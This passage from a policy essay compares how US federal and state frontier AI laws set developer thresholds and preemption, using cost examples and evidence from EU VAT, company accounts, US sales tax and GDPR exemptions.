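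The clauses in California and New York cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents, while Illinois's also covers the safety framework and the annual audit. All three let a developer meet a state duty in a different way, but they don't change which developers have the duty. A company with $600 million in revenue would still be a large frontier developer in Illinois if Congress set its own threshold at $5 billion. Morrison Foerster adds that the clauses make courts less likely to find implied preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state laws without Congress saying so.

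Under a federal minimum, Congress sets duties for the whole country and states may add to them. The revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarised in November appears to take this form, since stricter state laws would remain in force. Which state laws survive would depend largely on what "stricter" means in the final text. For example, a state law that required only incident reports, but from developers above 10^25 operations, would cover more developers than the July bill while requiring less of them.

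Preemption displaces state law, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would do this for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States whose attorneys general opted in could still receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, but no state could write its own rules on those subjects.

### What a shared threshold saves

A developer's annual compliance cost across n jurisdictions has three parts:

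total cost = n × s + w + n × p

Here s is the cost of finding out whether one jurisdiction's law applies. The cost of work the developer does once and uses everywhere, such as testing its models and writing a safety framework, is w. The cost of work particular to one jurisdiction, such as New York's disclosure statement or California's regular summaries of risks from internal use, is p. An exempt developer pays only n × s.

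Suppose there are five jurisdictions. Finding out costs $20,000 in each, the local work costs $40,000 in each, and the common work costs $700,000 in total. These invented figures add up to the $1 million a year used in earlier examples.

| Arrangement | Covered developer | Exempt developer |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds, separate filings | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Same threshold, separate filings | $920,000 | $20,000 |
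| Different thresholds, one set of filings accepted everywhere | $840,000 | $100,000 |
| Same threshold, one set of filings accepted everywhere | $760,000 | $20,000 |

With a shared threshold, each developer needs one legal analysis instead of five. Both save $80,000, which is 8% of the covered developer's cost and 80% of the exempt developer's. The covered developer still has to do the common work and file separately in each jurisdiction. It would save twice as much if the jurisdictions accepted one set of filings, even if their thresholds differed.

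A shared threshold would probably save most companies little, because they can already tell which side of each threshold they are on. OpenAI is clearly above all of them, and a company that fine-tunes small models can see within minutes that it is below. The benefit goes mainly to companies near a threshold, such as one with $480 million in revenue or one that has trained a model with about 9 × 10^25 operations. Even these companies would save little unless the jurisdictions also counted in the same way. The EU and the American states do not, so a developer selling in both places would need two calculations even if both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

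Developers can also reduce the work of complying with each jurisdiction's rules by following the strictest rule everywhere. For example, a company that reports every ordinary incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's longer one.

### How preemption can leave developers without any rules

When legislatures enact matching thresholds, a developer below them is exempt because each legislature has decided to exempt it. Federal preemption, by contrast, can exempt a developer that a state wants to cover. This happens when a bill sets a high threshold for federal duties but displaces state law for developers of every size, leaving those below the threshold covered by neither federal nor state law.

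The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to the text quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The ban covered models of every size, but the draft's federal duties applied only above a minimum revenue, so developers below that minimum would have been subject to neither those duties nor state laws of this kind.

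Developer A from the earlier comparison, which has no revenue, would therefore have had no federal duties as a frontier developer. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, and deployment as making the model available for use. If A kept its model for internal use, everything it did with the model would count as development, so the draft would probably have displaced A's state duties too, including incident reporting.

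If A released the model, the result would be less certain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. But the draft preserved generally applicable laws, common-law claims and, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, state laws on activities upon or after deployment. The states' transparency report is due by the day of release, so that requirement could be either preempted or preserved.

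#### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the new clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies" and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the clause is limited by subject, not by which developers the Act regulates. The U.S. House of Representatives text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects, and an AI developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless they only deploy it. Federal duties begin above 10^26 operations, so on its face the clause leaves a developer with a 5 × 10^25 model outside both federal and state rules.

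The bill's definitions allow a narrower reading. It defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a frontier developer's frontier model, and its clauses on disclosure and audits concern only catastrophic risks. A state could therefore argue that a smaller model cannot pose a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so the state may still require a safety framework for that model. The incident-reporting clause is harder to avoid because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size, and gives the theft of model weights as an example. If the narrower reading prevailed, states could require smaller developers to write safety frameworks but not to report thefts, even though reporting is less burdensome and easier to justify.

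Two other features could widen the gap. The official in charge can raise the compute threshold. If it rose to 10^27, for example, developers between the old and new figures would no longer have federal duties, but the ban on state rules would stay the same. The clause also has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's three-year freeze.

The bill would also create a temporary gap for the largest developers. It gives them a year to publish a safety framework, and gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. But it sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would normally begin when the bill became law. A company like OpenAI could then have no federal or state legal duty to maintain a safety framework for up to a year. Delaying preemption until each federal duty began would close the gap.

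Preemption can also remove some of the duties of a developer above the compute threshold. Developer C, the retailer, would be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, so state law would no longer require it to write a safety framework or, in Illinois, to have an annual audit.

#### AEGIS and the Senate draft

Anthropic's leaked AEGIS draft covers nearly the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc reports that the draft would preempt state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. In comments quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, identifies another provision that appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development or use.

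AEGIS would leave a gap if it displaced state duties for developers it does not cover. Under the June framework's financial test, the start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model just above 10^26 would have no federal duties, and it could lose its state duties too. But Anthropic also recommended in the framework preempting state law only for functions Congress has expressly taken over, such as "catastrophic-risk testing of covered models". If the bill followed that principle, states could still regulate the start-up.

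The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but less is public about it. If its duty to take reasonable steps applies to every developer, no developer is exempt. If senators exempt small companies but override state law for everyone, they will create the same gap as the House bills.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Where federal duties begin | Who could answer to neither government |
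|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of any model, for three years | Above a minimum revenue; main duties above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with too little revenue, at least until they release a model |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Above 10^26 operations | Developers below that level, most clearly for incident reports |
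| AEGIS, October 2026 | Some rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Unclear; above 10^25 operations plus a financial test if it follows the June framework | Developers below the financial test, if preemption extends to them |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, details unpublished | No size threshold reported | Unclear |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | None that are stricter, according to its summary | Text not public | Developers that no state chooses to cover |

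### One developer under all four forms

Suppose California lowers its compute threshold to 10^25 operations because training has become more efficient, while federal duties begin at 10^26. Developer E has no revenue, spends $300 million a year on AI and has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It is below the federal thresholds in the June draft, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, but in California it would have the reduced duties of a smaller frontier developer.

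| Form of harmonisation | What Developer E has to do |
|---|---|
| Identical thresholds | Nothing, if California gives up its change to stay in line at 10^26; reduced duties in all three states if they all move to 10^25 |
| Deemed compliance | California's reduced duties, with the option of reporting incidents under a designated federal standard |
| Federal minimum | California's reduced duties |
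| Preemption, as in the July FRONTIER Act | No incident reports, and possibly no transparency report |

Identical thresholds leave E uncovered only if California decides that uniformity is worth more than its reports. Under preemption, California has no such choice.

Deemed compliance can also let incident reports go unreviewed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must review every incident report from a frontier developer, but it can choose whether to review those from members of the public. E would count as a member of the public. If California let E use the federal system, E might comply with state law by sending reports that the department didn't have to review. California could avoid this by accepting federal reporting only from developers that federal law covers.

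### The case for one national rule

The strongest economic argument for preemption is that many other states may pass different laws. On the assumptions used earlier, a developer regulated by three states pays $880,000 a year, and one national rule would save it $120,000, or 14%. With fifty different state laws, it would pay $3.7 million, and a national rule would save it almost $3 million. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that technology groups already argue that differing state rules create an excessive burden, but this is hard to show with three nearly identical laws.

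Representative Jay Obernolte and the other sponsors want a single national standard for building AI models, with states keeping control over many of the models' uses. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Obernolte's office, includes a statement of support saying the draft would provide "a clear national standard for how AI models are developed" while preserving states' ability to protect children. This division has some logic because a developer trains a model once for the whole country. One state's rule about training therefore affects customers in other states, whereas a rule about chatbots for children can apply in one state only.

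The federal government could also regulate AI developers better than the states, as even some critics of the bills accept. Bullock opposes the June draft's preemption clause but thinks its federal rules would improve considerably on the state laws. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, and its agencies have no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. He expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. He also cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices in little detail. A federal agency with licensing and rulemaking powers could demand more.

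The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal as "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Developers those laws already cover would keep the same duties without the duplication. But the proposal would also fix the states' thresholds in federal law and, unless Congress limited preemption to covered developers, stop any state from lowering them.

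Investors who share David Sacks's worry about costs for small firms have a separate reason to want preemption. A federal exemption does little for a start-up if any state can cancel it. If Congress exempts developers below 10^26 FLOP and California then covers them from 10^25, a Texas start-up that puts its model online has to comply with California's rule, even though neither Congress nor Texas requires it to. On this view, the exemption is meant to keep developers below the federal threshold free of state duties too.

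That argument is persuasive if Congress has examined the exempt developers and judged them safe. It is weaker when the exemption comes from a figure legislators settled on as a compromise, and when models below the threshold catch up with older frontier models within about a year.

### The case for keeping state authority

State legislators argue that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI before it passes rules of its own. In May 2025 many of them signed an essay with the AI researcher Gary Marcus, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, opposing a clause in a federal budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years without creating any federal rules. Congress dropped the clause, which would have left all developers uncovered, including large ones. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress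 opposing a similar ban, as McGuireWoods notes.

The essay's weakest argument is that such a ban probably conflicts with the powers the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which clearly includes AI models sold online. The essay's practical argument has held up better. Three states have enacted frontier laws since it appeared, and Congress has enacted none. States can also correct a mistaken threshold faster than Congress can, and one state can try a threshold of 10^25 without committing the others.

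Bullock wants Congress to displace state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting only where it replaces them with strong federal rules on the same subjects, an exchange he calls one-to-one preemption. He considers the June draft harmful overall because its clause would displace much more. Courts have often judged a state law by its effects rather than by what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court, for example, held that federal law displaced a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, Bullock thinks the draft would displace laws in Texas and Colorado, and possibly child-safety rules for chatbots, if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. He is more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks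 grow. Those laws could include a lower compute threshold.

Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he repeatedly leaves out the word "model". The draft would displace laws on developing AI *models*, which few companies do, but not laws on developing the far more numerous products that use them. Idaho's chatbot law, for instance, applies to whoever offers the service, and a company can comply by adding filters, parental controls and crisis messages, without retraining a model. The reply is convincing about laws like Idaho's. On Colorado, it concedes only that the draft might protect some model developers.

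The disagreement matters little for small developers, though, because both authors accept that the draft would displace the three frontier laws, which give smaller frontier developers their duties. Even a clause that covers few subjects leaves a gap if some developers lose state duties without gaining federal ones, so even one-to-one preemption has to match developers as well as subjects.

Anthropic's position shows how hard it is to keep a rule narrow when drafting it. In June it wrote that Congress should preempt state law only after enacting a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. After the AEGIS leak, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, replied that the leaked bill was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's own test it should not preempt state law. Anthropic's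 Anthony Cimino defended the narrow aim in a statement reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, but said the revised wording would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

Cimino also gave the political reason for preemption: some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation, so they want limits on the states in exchange for federal duties. Supporters of those duties may have to concede less from January, when Democrats, who have largely resisted preemption, take control of both chambers.

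A federal minimum avoids the gap, and it lets states respond when a threshold goes out of date. It also gives California and New York a reason to test new duties that Congress can later adopt. But it does little to reduce the number of laws a developer has to follow, and it can leave small companies with more of them than large ones. If Congress displaced state law only for the developers it covered, OpenAI would have one set of rules, while Developer E, with a much smaller model and no revenue, might have to follow several.

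Congress could reduce that problem by adding a basic federal tier for developers below its main threshold. The tier would impose duties such as incident reporting and displace state rules only on those duties. E would then report to one office instead of several. The U.S. House text already has such a tier for developers with little revenue, but it starts at 10^26 operations, so E would benefit only if Congress also lowered that figure.

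## Evidence from shared exemptions in tax, accounting and data protection

Governments have shared small-firm exemptions in tax, accounting and data protection long enough to provide some evidence of what sharing saves. EU countries share a VAT scheme for small businesses, size classes for company accounts and an exemption from one data protection duty. Most American states have copied a single small-seller threshold for sales tax. Most savings that officials quote are forecasts made before the rules took effect, and measured results are scarcer.

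### VAT: different thresholds under a common cap

EU countries have long exempted small businesses from charging VAT, but until 2025 each country exempted only its own businesses, according to a European Parliament summary. A French potter at a Belgian craft market had to charge Belgian VAT from the first sale, while a Belgian potter could be exempt. Since 1 January 2025, the French potter can also claim the Belgian exemption if their sales in Belgium are below the Belgian threshold and their sales across the EU do not exceed €100,000 a year. No country may set its threshold above €85,000.

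The second condition stops a fairly large business from counting as small everywhere. Without a cap, if every country set its threshold at €85,000, a company with €80,000 of sales in each of the 27 member states would charge no VAT on its €2.16 million of total sales.

The member states agreed on the cap and the procedure but not on a common threshold. When the scheme began, Germany's threshold was €25,000, France's was €85,000 for goods and €37,500 for most services, and Spain had no such exemption. Thresholds also differed before the scheme. Malta, for example, had obtained special permission for a threshold of €20,000, according to the European Commission.

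The simpler procedure saves a small business work. According to a guide by the European Commission, the business registers once, with its home tax authority, and receives a single "EX number" that is valid in every country where it claims the exemption. It then files one quarterly report of its turnover in all the member states. In an example from the Commission's *Applying the cross-border SME scheme*, a business that notifies its home authority on 3 February can use another country's exemption from 5 March. The wait is longer if the authorities want to investigate possible tax evasion.

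Tax authorities therefore know which businesses use the scheme abroad and how close each one is to the cap, although they depend on figures that the businesses report themselves. AI developers that are out of scope in the American states give regulators no such information.

When the Commission proposed the reform in January 2018, it forecast that small businesses' VAT compliance costs would fall by up to 18%. That forecast covered a broader scheme than the one now in force. The proposal also offered simpler paperwork to businesses with up to €2 million in turnover that do charge VAT, but the member states dropped that part. Businesses of that size make up about 98% of EU enterprises, according to the Commission, so the dropped part could have accounted for much of the saving. The scheme has been running for less than two years, and the 18% is still a forecast.

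Take-up may be modest because the directive does not let a business reclaim the VAT on purchases it makes for exempt sales in other countries (Official Journal of the European Union, 2020). Suppose a business sells €20,000 of goods to private customers in a country with 20% VAT and keeps its prices the same. With the exemption, it keeps €3,333 that it would otherwise owe in tax. But if it paid €1,600 of VAT on materials for those goods, the gain falls to €1,733. If its customers are companies that can reclaim VAT, it gains nothing from the exemption and still loses the €1,600. Many exempt British companies registered for VAT anyway, probably for the same reason.

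Instead of using the exemption, businesses that sell to consumers abroad can declare VAT for all member states in one return through the One Stop Shop, available since July 2021. *The new special VAT scheme for EU SMEs*, a sponsored article in International Tax Review, warns that using the exemption across borders may bring more complicated obligations than using it at home. Tax advisers have an interest in making the rules sound difficult, but a business that already files one return may see little reason to switch to the exemption's quarterly report.

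Older evidence also suggests that differences in procedure are expensive. A 2011 evaluation of EU VAT, cited in Nykiel-Mateo's (2020) article on the reform, estimated that reducing the differences between national VAT procedures by 10% could raise trade within the EU by up to 3.7%. I would not rely on the exact figure, because it comes from a statistical model rather than from observing countries as they aligned their rules. But the estimate concerns forms, deadlines and registration, all of which countries could align while keeping different thresholds.

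### Company accounts: common classes, national audit rules

The EU's 2013 Accounting Directive sorts companies into size classes by staff, turnover and balance sheet total. A company can exceed one of the three limits for its class and still remain in it, and it normally changes class only after meeting another class's criteria for two consecutive years.

| Class | Staff | Turnover limit, 2013 | Turnover limit from 2024 | Balance sheet limit from 2024 |
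|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 10 | €700,000 | €900,000 | €450,000 |
| Small | 50 | €8 million (up to €12 million if a country chose) | €10 million (up to €15 million) | €5 million (up to €7.5 million) |
| Medium | 250 | €40 million | €50 million | €25 million |

The two-out-of-three rule makes it harder for a company to avoid a size class by adjusting a single number. But like the EU's SME definition, it can classify an unlisted laboratory as small if it has few staff and no sales, even if it has billions in the bank.

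The Commission raised the financial limits for company size classes by about a quarter in October 2023. Prices had risen by 24% in the euro area and 27% in the EU as a whole since the start of 2013, so a company that raised its prices with inflation could have moved up a class without selling anything more. The change also affected sustainability reporting, because the EU had used the same classes to decide which companies must report. When several laws share a threshold, correcting it for one law changes which companies the others cover.

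EU law requires medium-sized and large companies to have an outside auditor check their accounts, but lets each member state decide whether small companies need an audit too. A federal minimum in American AI law would work the same way. Member states have made different choices. Germany exempts all small companies. Sweden required audits of all limited companies until 2010, then exempted only those that exceeded no more than one of three much lower limits, including turnover of 3 million kronor (about €300,000) and three employees. A company with €4 million in turnover, €2 million in assets and 20 staff could therefore go without an audit in Germany but not in Sweden.

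The directive did set a common limit on what governments can require in small companies' accounts. A country may require only a limited list of explanatory notes, so it cannot add disclosures of its own. A similar limit on what states can require in a transparency report would save an AI developer some work, even if each state kept its own threshold.

The best evidence on audit exemption comes from Britain, which raised its turnover limit for the exemption from £1 million to £5.6 million in 2004, while still an EU member. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied private companies that had previously needed an audit and could now choose. Credit ratings rose for companies that kept the audit, even though nothing about their accounts had changed, and fell for those that dropped it. Choosing to pay for an audit showed lenders that a company had little to hide, which was impossible when every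 company had to have one. Asad Kausar, Nemit Shroff and Hal White found that British companies that kept a voluntary audit later borrowed and invested more.

These findings support an exemption, because it created information that the old rule had suppressed. I doubt they apply well to AI safety. A bank that lends to an unaudited company may lose its own money, so it considers whether a borrower has been audited. An AI developer's customers would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, so most would have little reason to pay more for a model whose developer had volunteered for an audit.

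In 2017 Sweden's National Audit Office examined the 2010 reform that let small companies go without an auditor. The government had expected the reform to help these companies grow by cutting their costs, but the office found that companies without an auditor had grown more slowly than those that kept one. It also concluded that the reform had increased the risk of tax evasion and other economic crime, and recommended restoring the audit requirement. The slower growth is weak evidence against the reform, because owners who don't plan to expand are more likely to drop the audit. The risk of crime is more serious, because taxpayers and creditors bear the losses while the company keeps the savings.

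Compulsory audits also appear to keep some small firms out of a market. In a 2021 study, Matthias Breuer compared industries across Europe in which national thresholds covered different shares of companies. His results suggest that requiring more companies to publish accounts increased competition, while requiring more of them to have audits mainly added a fixed cost that discouraged small entrants. Publishing information is usually cheap, and outsiders can use it. AI transparency reports and AI audits could differ in the same way, although a report is less useful when the details that matter are confidential.

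### Sales tax: copying one number

American states adopted nearly the same sales tax exemption for small sellers by copying each other. GAO's *Sales Taxes* (2017) describes a 1992 Supreme Court decision that let a state make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a substantial presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. South Dakota challenged this rule with a law covering any seller that had more than $100,000 in sales, or at least 200 transactions, in the state in a year. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with the state and counted the exemption for small sellers in the law's favour.

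Most other legislatures then adopted the same figure, which the court had seen and not objected to. All 45 states with a statewide sales tax, and the District of Columbia, had rules for remote sellers by June 2021, according to GAO. A few large states chose higher thresholds, including California and Texas at $500,000.

The same sales threshold can exempt quite different sellers in different states. South Dakota has about 900,000 residents and Pennsylvania about 13 million, yet both set the threshold at $100,000 of in-state sales. A retailer that sells one cent's worth of goods per resident in every state has sales of $9,000 in South Dakota, where it is exempt, and $130,000 in Pennsylvania, where it is not. States that copy each other's AI thresholds avoid this problem because their AI laws count a developer's total revenue, wherever it comes from.

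States that copied South Dakota's threshold also copied a mistake, the 200-transaction count. A seller of $5 stickers reached 200 transactions with $1,000 in sales, on which a 6% tax comes to $60. That is too little to justify making a business register and file returns in another state. More than a dozen states have since dropped the transaction count, including South Dakota in July 2023 and Illinois in January 2026. Each state had to change its own law, so the correction took years, and in the meantime the rules were less uniform than they had been at the start.

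Legislatures coordinated the rest of the system much less. According to GAO, states calculate the thresholds differently. Some count all of a company's sales and others only taxable ones, and they differ on whether to include sales through an online marketplace such as Amazon. A business with $120,000 in sales, of which $90,000 is taxable, can therefore be above a $100,000 threshold in one state and below the same threshold in another. It also has to deal with tax rates, definitions of taxable goods and filing dates that vary by state.

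Twenty-four states have tried to align these details by joining the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which standardises definitions and registration and gives many remote sellers free tax software. California, Texas, New York and Florida have not joined, so a business that sells nationwide has to deal with both the common system and the separate ones.

GAO's *Remote Sales Tax* (2022) found that businesses still faced substantial compliance costs and uncertainty, and recommended that Congress consider national rules. Straight's *GAO to Congress* reports that some sellers had shifted resources away from certain states to avoid becoming liable there. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the patchwork that AI companies fear, and it arose among states that mostly shared a threshold.

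The gain in revenue is easier to measure than the cost. In 2017 GAO forecast that state and local governments could collect another $8 billion to $13 billion a year if they could tax all remote sales. In 2021, 33 states reported $23.1 billion from remote sales. The forecast covered only additional revenue, whereas the reported total probably includes tax that big retailers were already collecting. Online shopping had also grown enormously during the pandemic, so the higher total does not show that the reform did far better than expected.

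A seller with $90,000 in sales in each of the 44 sales-tax states outside its own could have almost $4 million in sales and collect no tax on any of them. In theory the customers owe the tax instead, but few private customers pay it. The EU's €100,000 cap is meant to prevent this, but each American state wrote its own law and none set a national limit.

For many small sellers, however, the threshold matters less than the rules for online marketplaces. By June 2021, all but one of these states required marketplaces to collect tax on their sellers' behalf. A few large firms therefore do most of the work for many small ones, as Etsy does for a potter who sells through its site. In AI, cloud companies could similarly report large training runs on their chips, but they could not write a developer's safety framework on its behalf.

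### Data protection: an exemption that seldom applied

GDPR has the same text in every member state, so its small-firm exemption is the most harmonised of the four, but it has also been the least useful. The regulation requires organisations to keep a written record of how they use personal data, and since 2018 it has exempted those with fewer than 250 staff. But a small organisation must still keep records if its use of data is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as health information.

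Almost any business with an employee handles that employee's data every month to pay wages, which is not occasional, so it loses the exemption. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 01/2025* (2025), the EU's board of data protection regulators and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions accept that even firms with one or a few employees typically fell outside the exemption. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) estimates that at least 38% of the EU's 26 million SMEs, or about 10 million, had to keep records because they had staff. Others would have to because they regularly handle customers' data.

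In May 2025 the Commission proposed to raise the limit to 750 staff and to require records only where the use of data was likely to result in a high risk. Its forecast of the saving is worth following, because it shows which change did the work. The officials assumed that 9 million of the 10 million SMEs do nothing high-risk with data and that half of those spend half an hour a year on their records. At €29.40 an hour, the saving is

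4.5 million × 0.5 × €29.40 ≈ €66 million a year

For the 38,000 small mid-caps that the higher limit would add, the same method gives

38,000 × 0.5 × €29.40 ≈ €560,000 a year

Narrowing the exceptions therefore accounts for more than 99% of the forecast saving, and the new headcount limit for less than 1%. The data protection authorities also wrote that removing two of the exceptions might have more effect than raising the limit. Political attention nevertheless went mostly to the headcount.

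The saving for each firm is also tiny, at €14.70 a year. The European Commission conceded that it had no factual data to support its main assumptions, and that some firms might lose part of the saving because good records help them avoid fines. It had forecast that the whole package of measures, including this one, would save €400 million a year (European Commission, 2025).

The headcount threshold rose twice in about a year. The Commission mentioned 500 staff in a letter of May 2025 and proposed 750 two weeks later. The data protection authorities asked it to explain why that number suited data protection. In June 2026 negotiators for the member states and Parliament agreed on 1,000, in a text published as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026). Parliament approved the text in November by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Italpress' *Il Parlamento europeo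 dà il via libera a "Small mid cap"*. At the end of that month it still needed the Council's formal adoption, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

Under the agreed text, a company with fewer than 1,000 staff must still record any use of data that is likely to result in a high risk. It must also keep records if its main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling sensitive data in bulk. It no longer has to record its other, harmless uses of data just because one use is risky.

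The new exemption is better designed than the old one, but a company still has to assess the risk before it knows whether it is exempt. In *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, Roccia expects the reform to change "barely anything", partly for this reason and partly because many companies will find the records useful anyway. Capability thresholds for AI models have the same weakness, and testing a model costs far more than half an hour of record-keeping.

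The only size limit in the agreed text of the exemption is on headcount. The exemption is therefore broader than press accounts suggest, since they describe the reform as help for small mid-caps, a class that also has limits on turnover or assets. A company with 900 staff and €5 billion in turnover would qualify for its low-risk uses of data. The data protection authorities had recommended tying the exemption to the standard size classes, which would have excluded such a company.

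The reform also undermined the EU's attempt to standardise the definition of a small mid-cap. The Commission recommended a common definition in May 2025, but by the end of 2026 the term had several meanings.

| Where the term applies | Staff | Financial limits |
|---|---|---|
| State aid rules, before the 2025 definition | Up to 499 | Turnover of €100 million or balance sheet of €86 million |
| AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Fewer than 750 | Turnover of €150 million or balance sheet of €129 million |
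| GDPR, text agreed in June 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Turnover of €200 million or balance sheet of €172 million |
| Rules on share prospectuses, text agreed in June 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Turnover of €200 million and balance sheet of €172 million, but a company needs to meet only two of the three limits |

A company with 900 staff and €180 million in turnover would be a small mid-cap under the GDPR and a large company under the AI Act. If it sold an AI recruitment tool, it would have to check its size under both laws. The negotiators noticed this problem and asked the Commission to list the existing definitions within five years and consider harmonising them further. One legislature could not keep to a single number for 14 months, even with a recommended definition available, which makes me doubt that California, Congress and the EU would keep to one for long.

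### How AI safety differs

In these four fields, wrongly exempting one business does little harm, but many such mistakes add up. If a VAT threshold wrongly exempts 1,000 businesses that would each have paid €5,000 a year, the government loses €5 million a year. It can see the loss in its accounts and lower the threshold. The harms that AI safety laws address would be rare and could be very large, so wrongly exempting a single developer might account for nearly all the harm an exemption ever causes.

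Rare harms are also hard to learn from. Suppose that 20 exempt developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The probability of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the exemption would very likely look harmless whether or not it was a mistake. Even if the annual chance were ten times higher, the probability of no catastrophe would be 13%. Sweden's auditors could compare thousands of companies with and without an audit after seven years, but an AI regulator will have no comparable evidence and must rely on tests of models and reports of near misses.

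The savings from sharing a threshold are also smaller in AI. The GDPR reform saves each firm less than the price of a lunch, but millions of firms benefit, whereas very few AI developers are anywhere near 10^26 operations. If 20 of them each saved $80,000 a year, as in the five-jurisdiction example, the total would be $1.6 million a year. Raising the annual chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 1 in 625 would cancel that saving, as would raising the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 62,500. A shared threshold is therefore not worth adopting if it makes the rules even slightly worse at catching dangerous developers, and if it makes them slightly better, the added safety is worth far more than the reduction in paperwork.

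Tax authorities need a crude size test because they cannot examine millions of businesses one by one. Far fewer AI developers are near the threshold, so a regulator could know each of them by name and decide doubtful cases individually, as the European Commission can when it designates a model below 10^25 operations. But a change in an AI threshold might affect only two or three companies, each with a strong reason to lobby over it and more influence than any small seller had over the transaction count in tax rules.

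The most important difference is that a badly chosen VAT threshold mainly harms the country that chose it, whereas an exempt AI developer could cause harm in any country. Germany loses the revenue from the businesses it exempts from VAT, so it has a good reason to choose its threshold carefully, and France can choose another number without much harm to anyone. With AI, a state with a tenth of the potential victims, acting only in its own interest, would ignore nine-tenths of the benefit of regulating a developer. If its own companies bear most of the compliance costs, it will tend to exempt too many of them. A state with no AI companies would be tempted to exempt too few, because developers elsewhere would pay to comply with its rules.

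Both temptations are reasons for jurisdictions to coordinate, and the EU's VAT cap suggests they could do so by agreeing on a maximum exemption. Member states agreed on how high a national exemption could go without agreeing on a common threshold. This was enough to stop a generous exemption in one country from making a sizeable company count as a small business everywhere.

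## One threshold or several, and how to keep them current

Legislators could agree on a maximum exemption and let each jurisdiction set its own threshold within it, as EU countries did for VAT, or they could all enact the same threshold. A single threshold is simpler and gives companies one less reason to move. Separate thresholds let each government account for its regulator's capacity, allow results to be compared, and limit the damage when one legislature chooses badly. For AI, some of these advantages are much weaker than others.

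Developers that sell their models have little to gain by relocating. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, and that California's may reach companies elsewhere because it is not expressly limited to developers based there. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Texas and keeps selling online probably stays subject to both. Moving could help a laboratory that uses its model only internally, but a threshold shared by three states would not prevent this, because the laboratory could move to a state with no frontier law.

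A regulator's capacity matters little while the laws cover so few companies. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI. The true number was probably higher, since many companies don't disclose their training compute. But even a small office can read a dozen safety frameworks. A threshold of 10^25 operations would mean more work, so a state with few technical staff might reasonably choose a higher threshold than the European Commission.

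CSIS calls the states laboratories of democracy and finds that their most demanding bills failed while the modest ones became law. That is evidence of what legislators will accept, but little evidence of which rules prevent harm. A proper comparison needs similar developers under different rules, but the largest companies sell everywhere and have to follow all the laws at once. A state with a lower threshold would still learn something, because it would receive reports on models that are exempt elsewhere. Michigan's HB 4668, for example, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in the previous 12 months.

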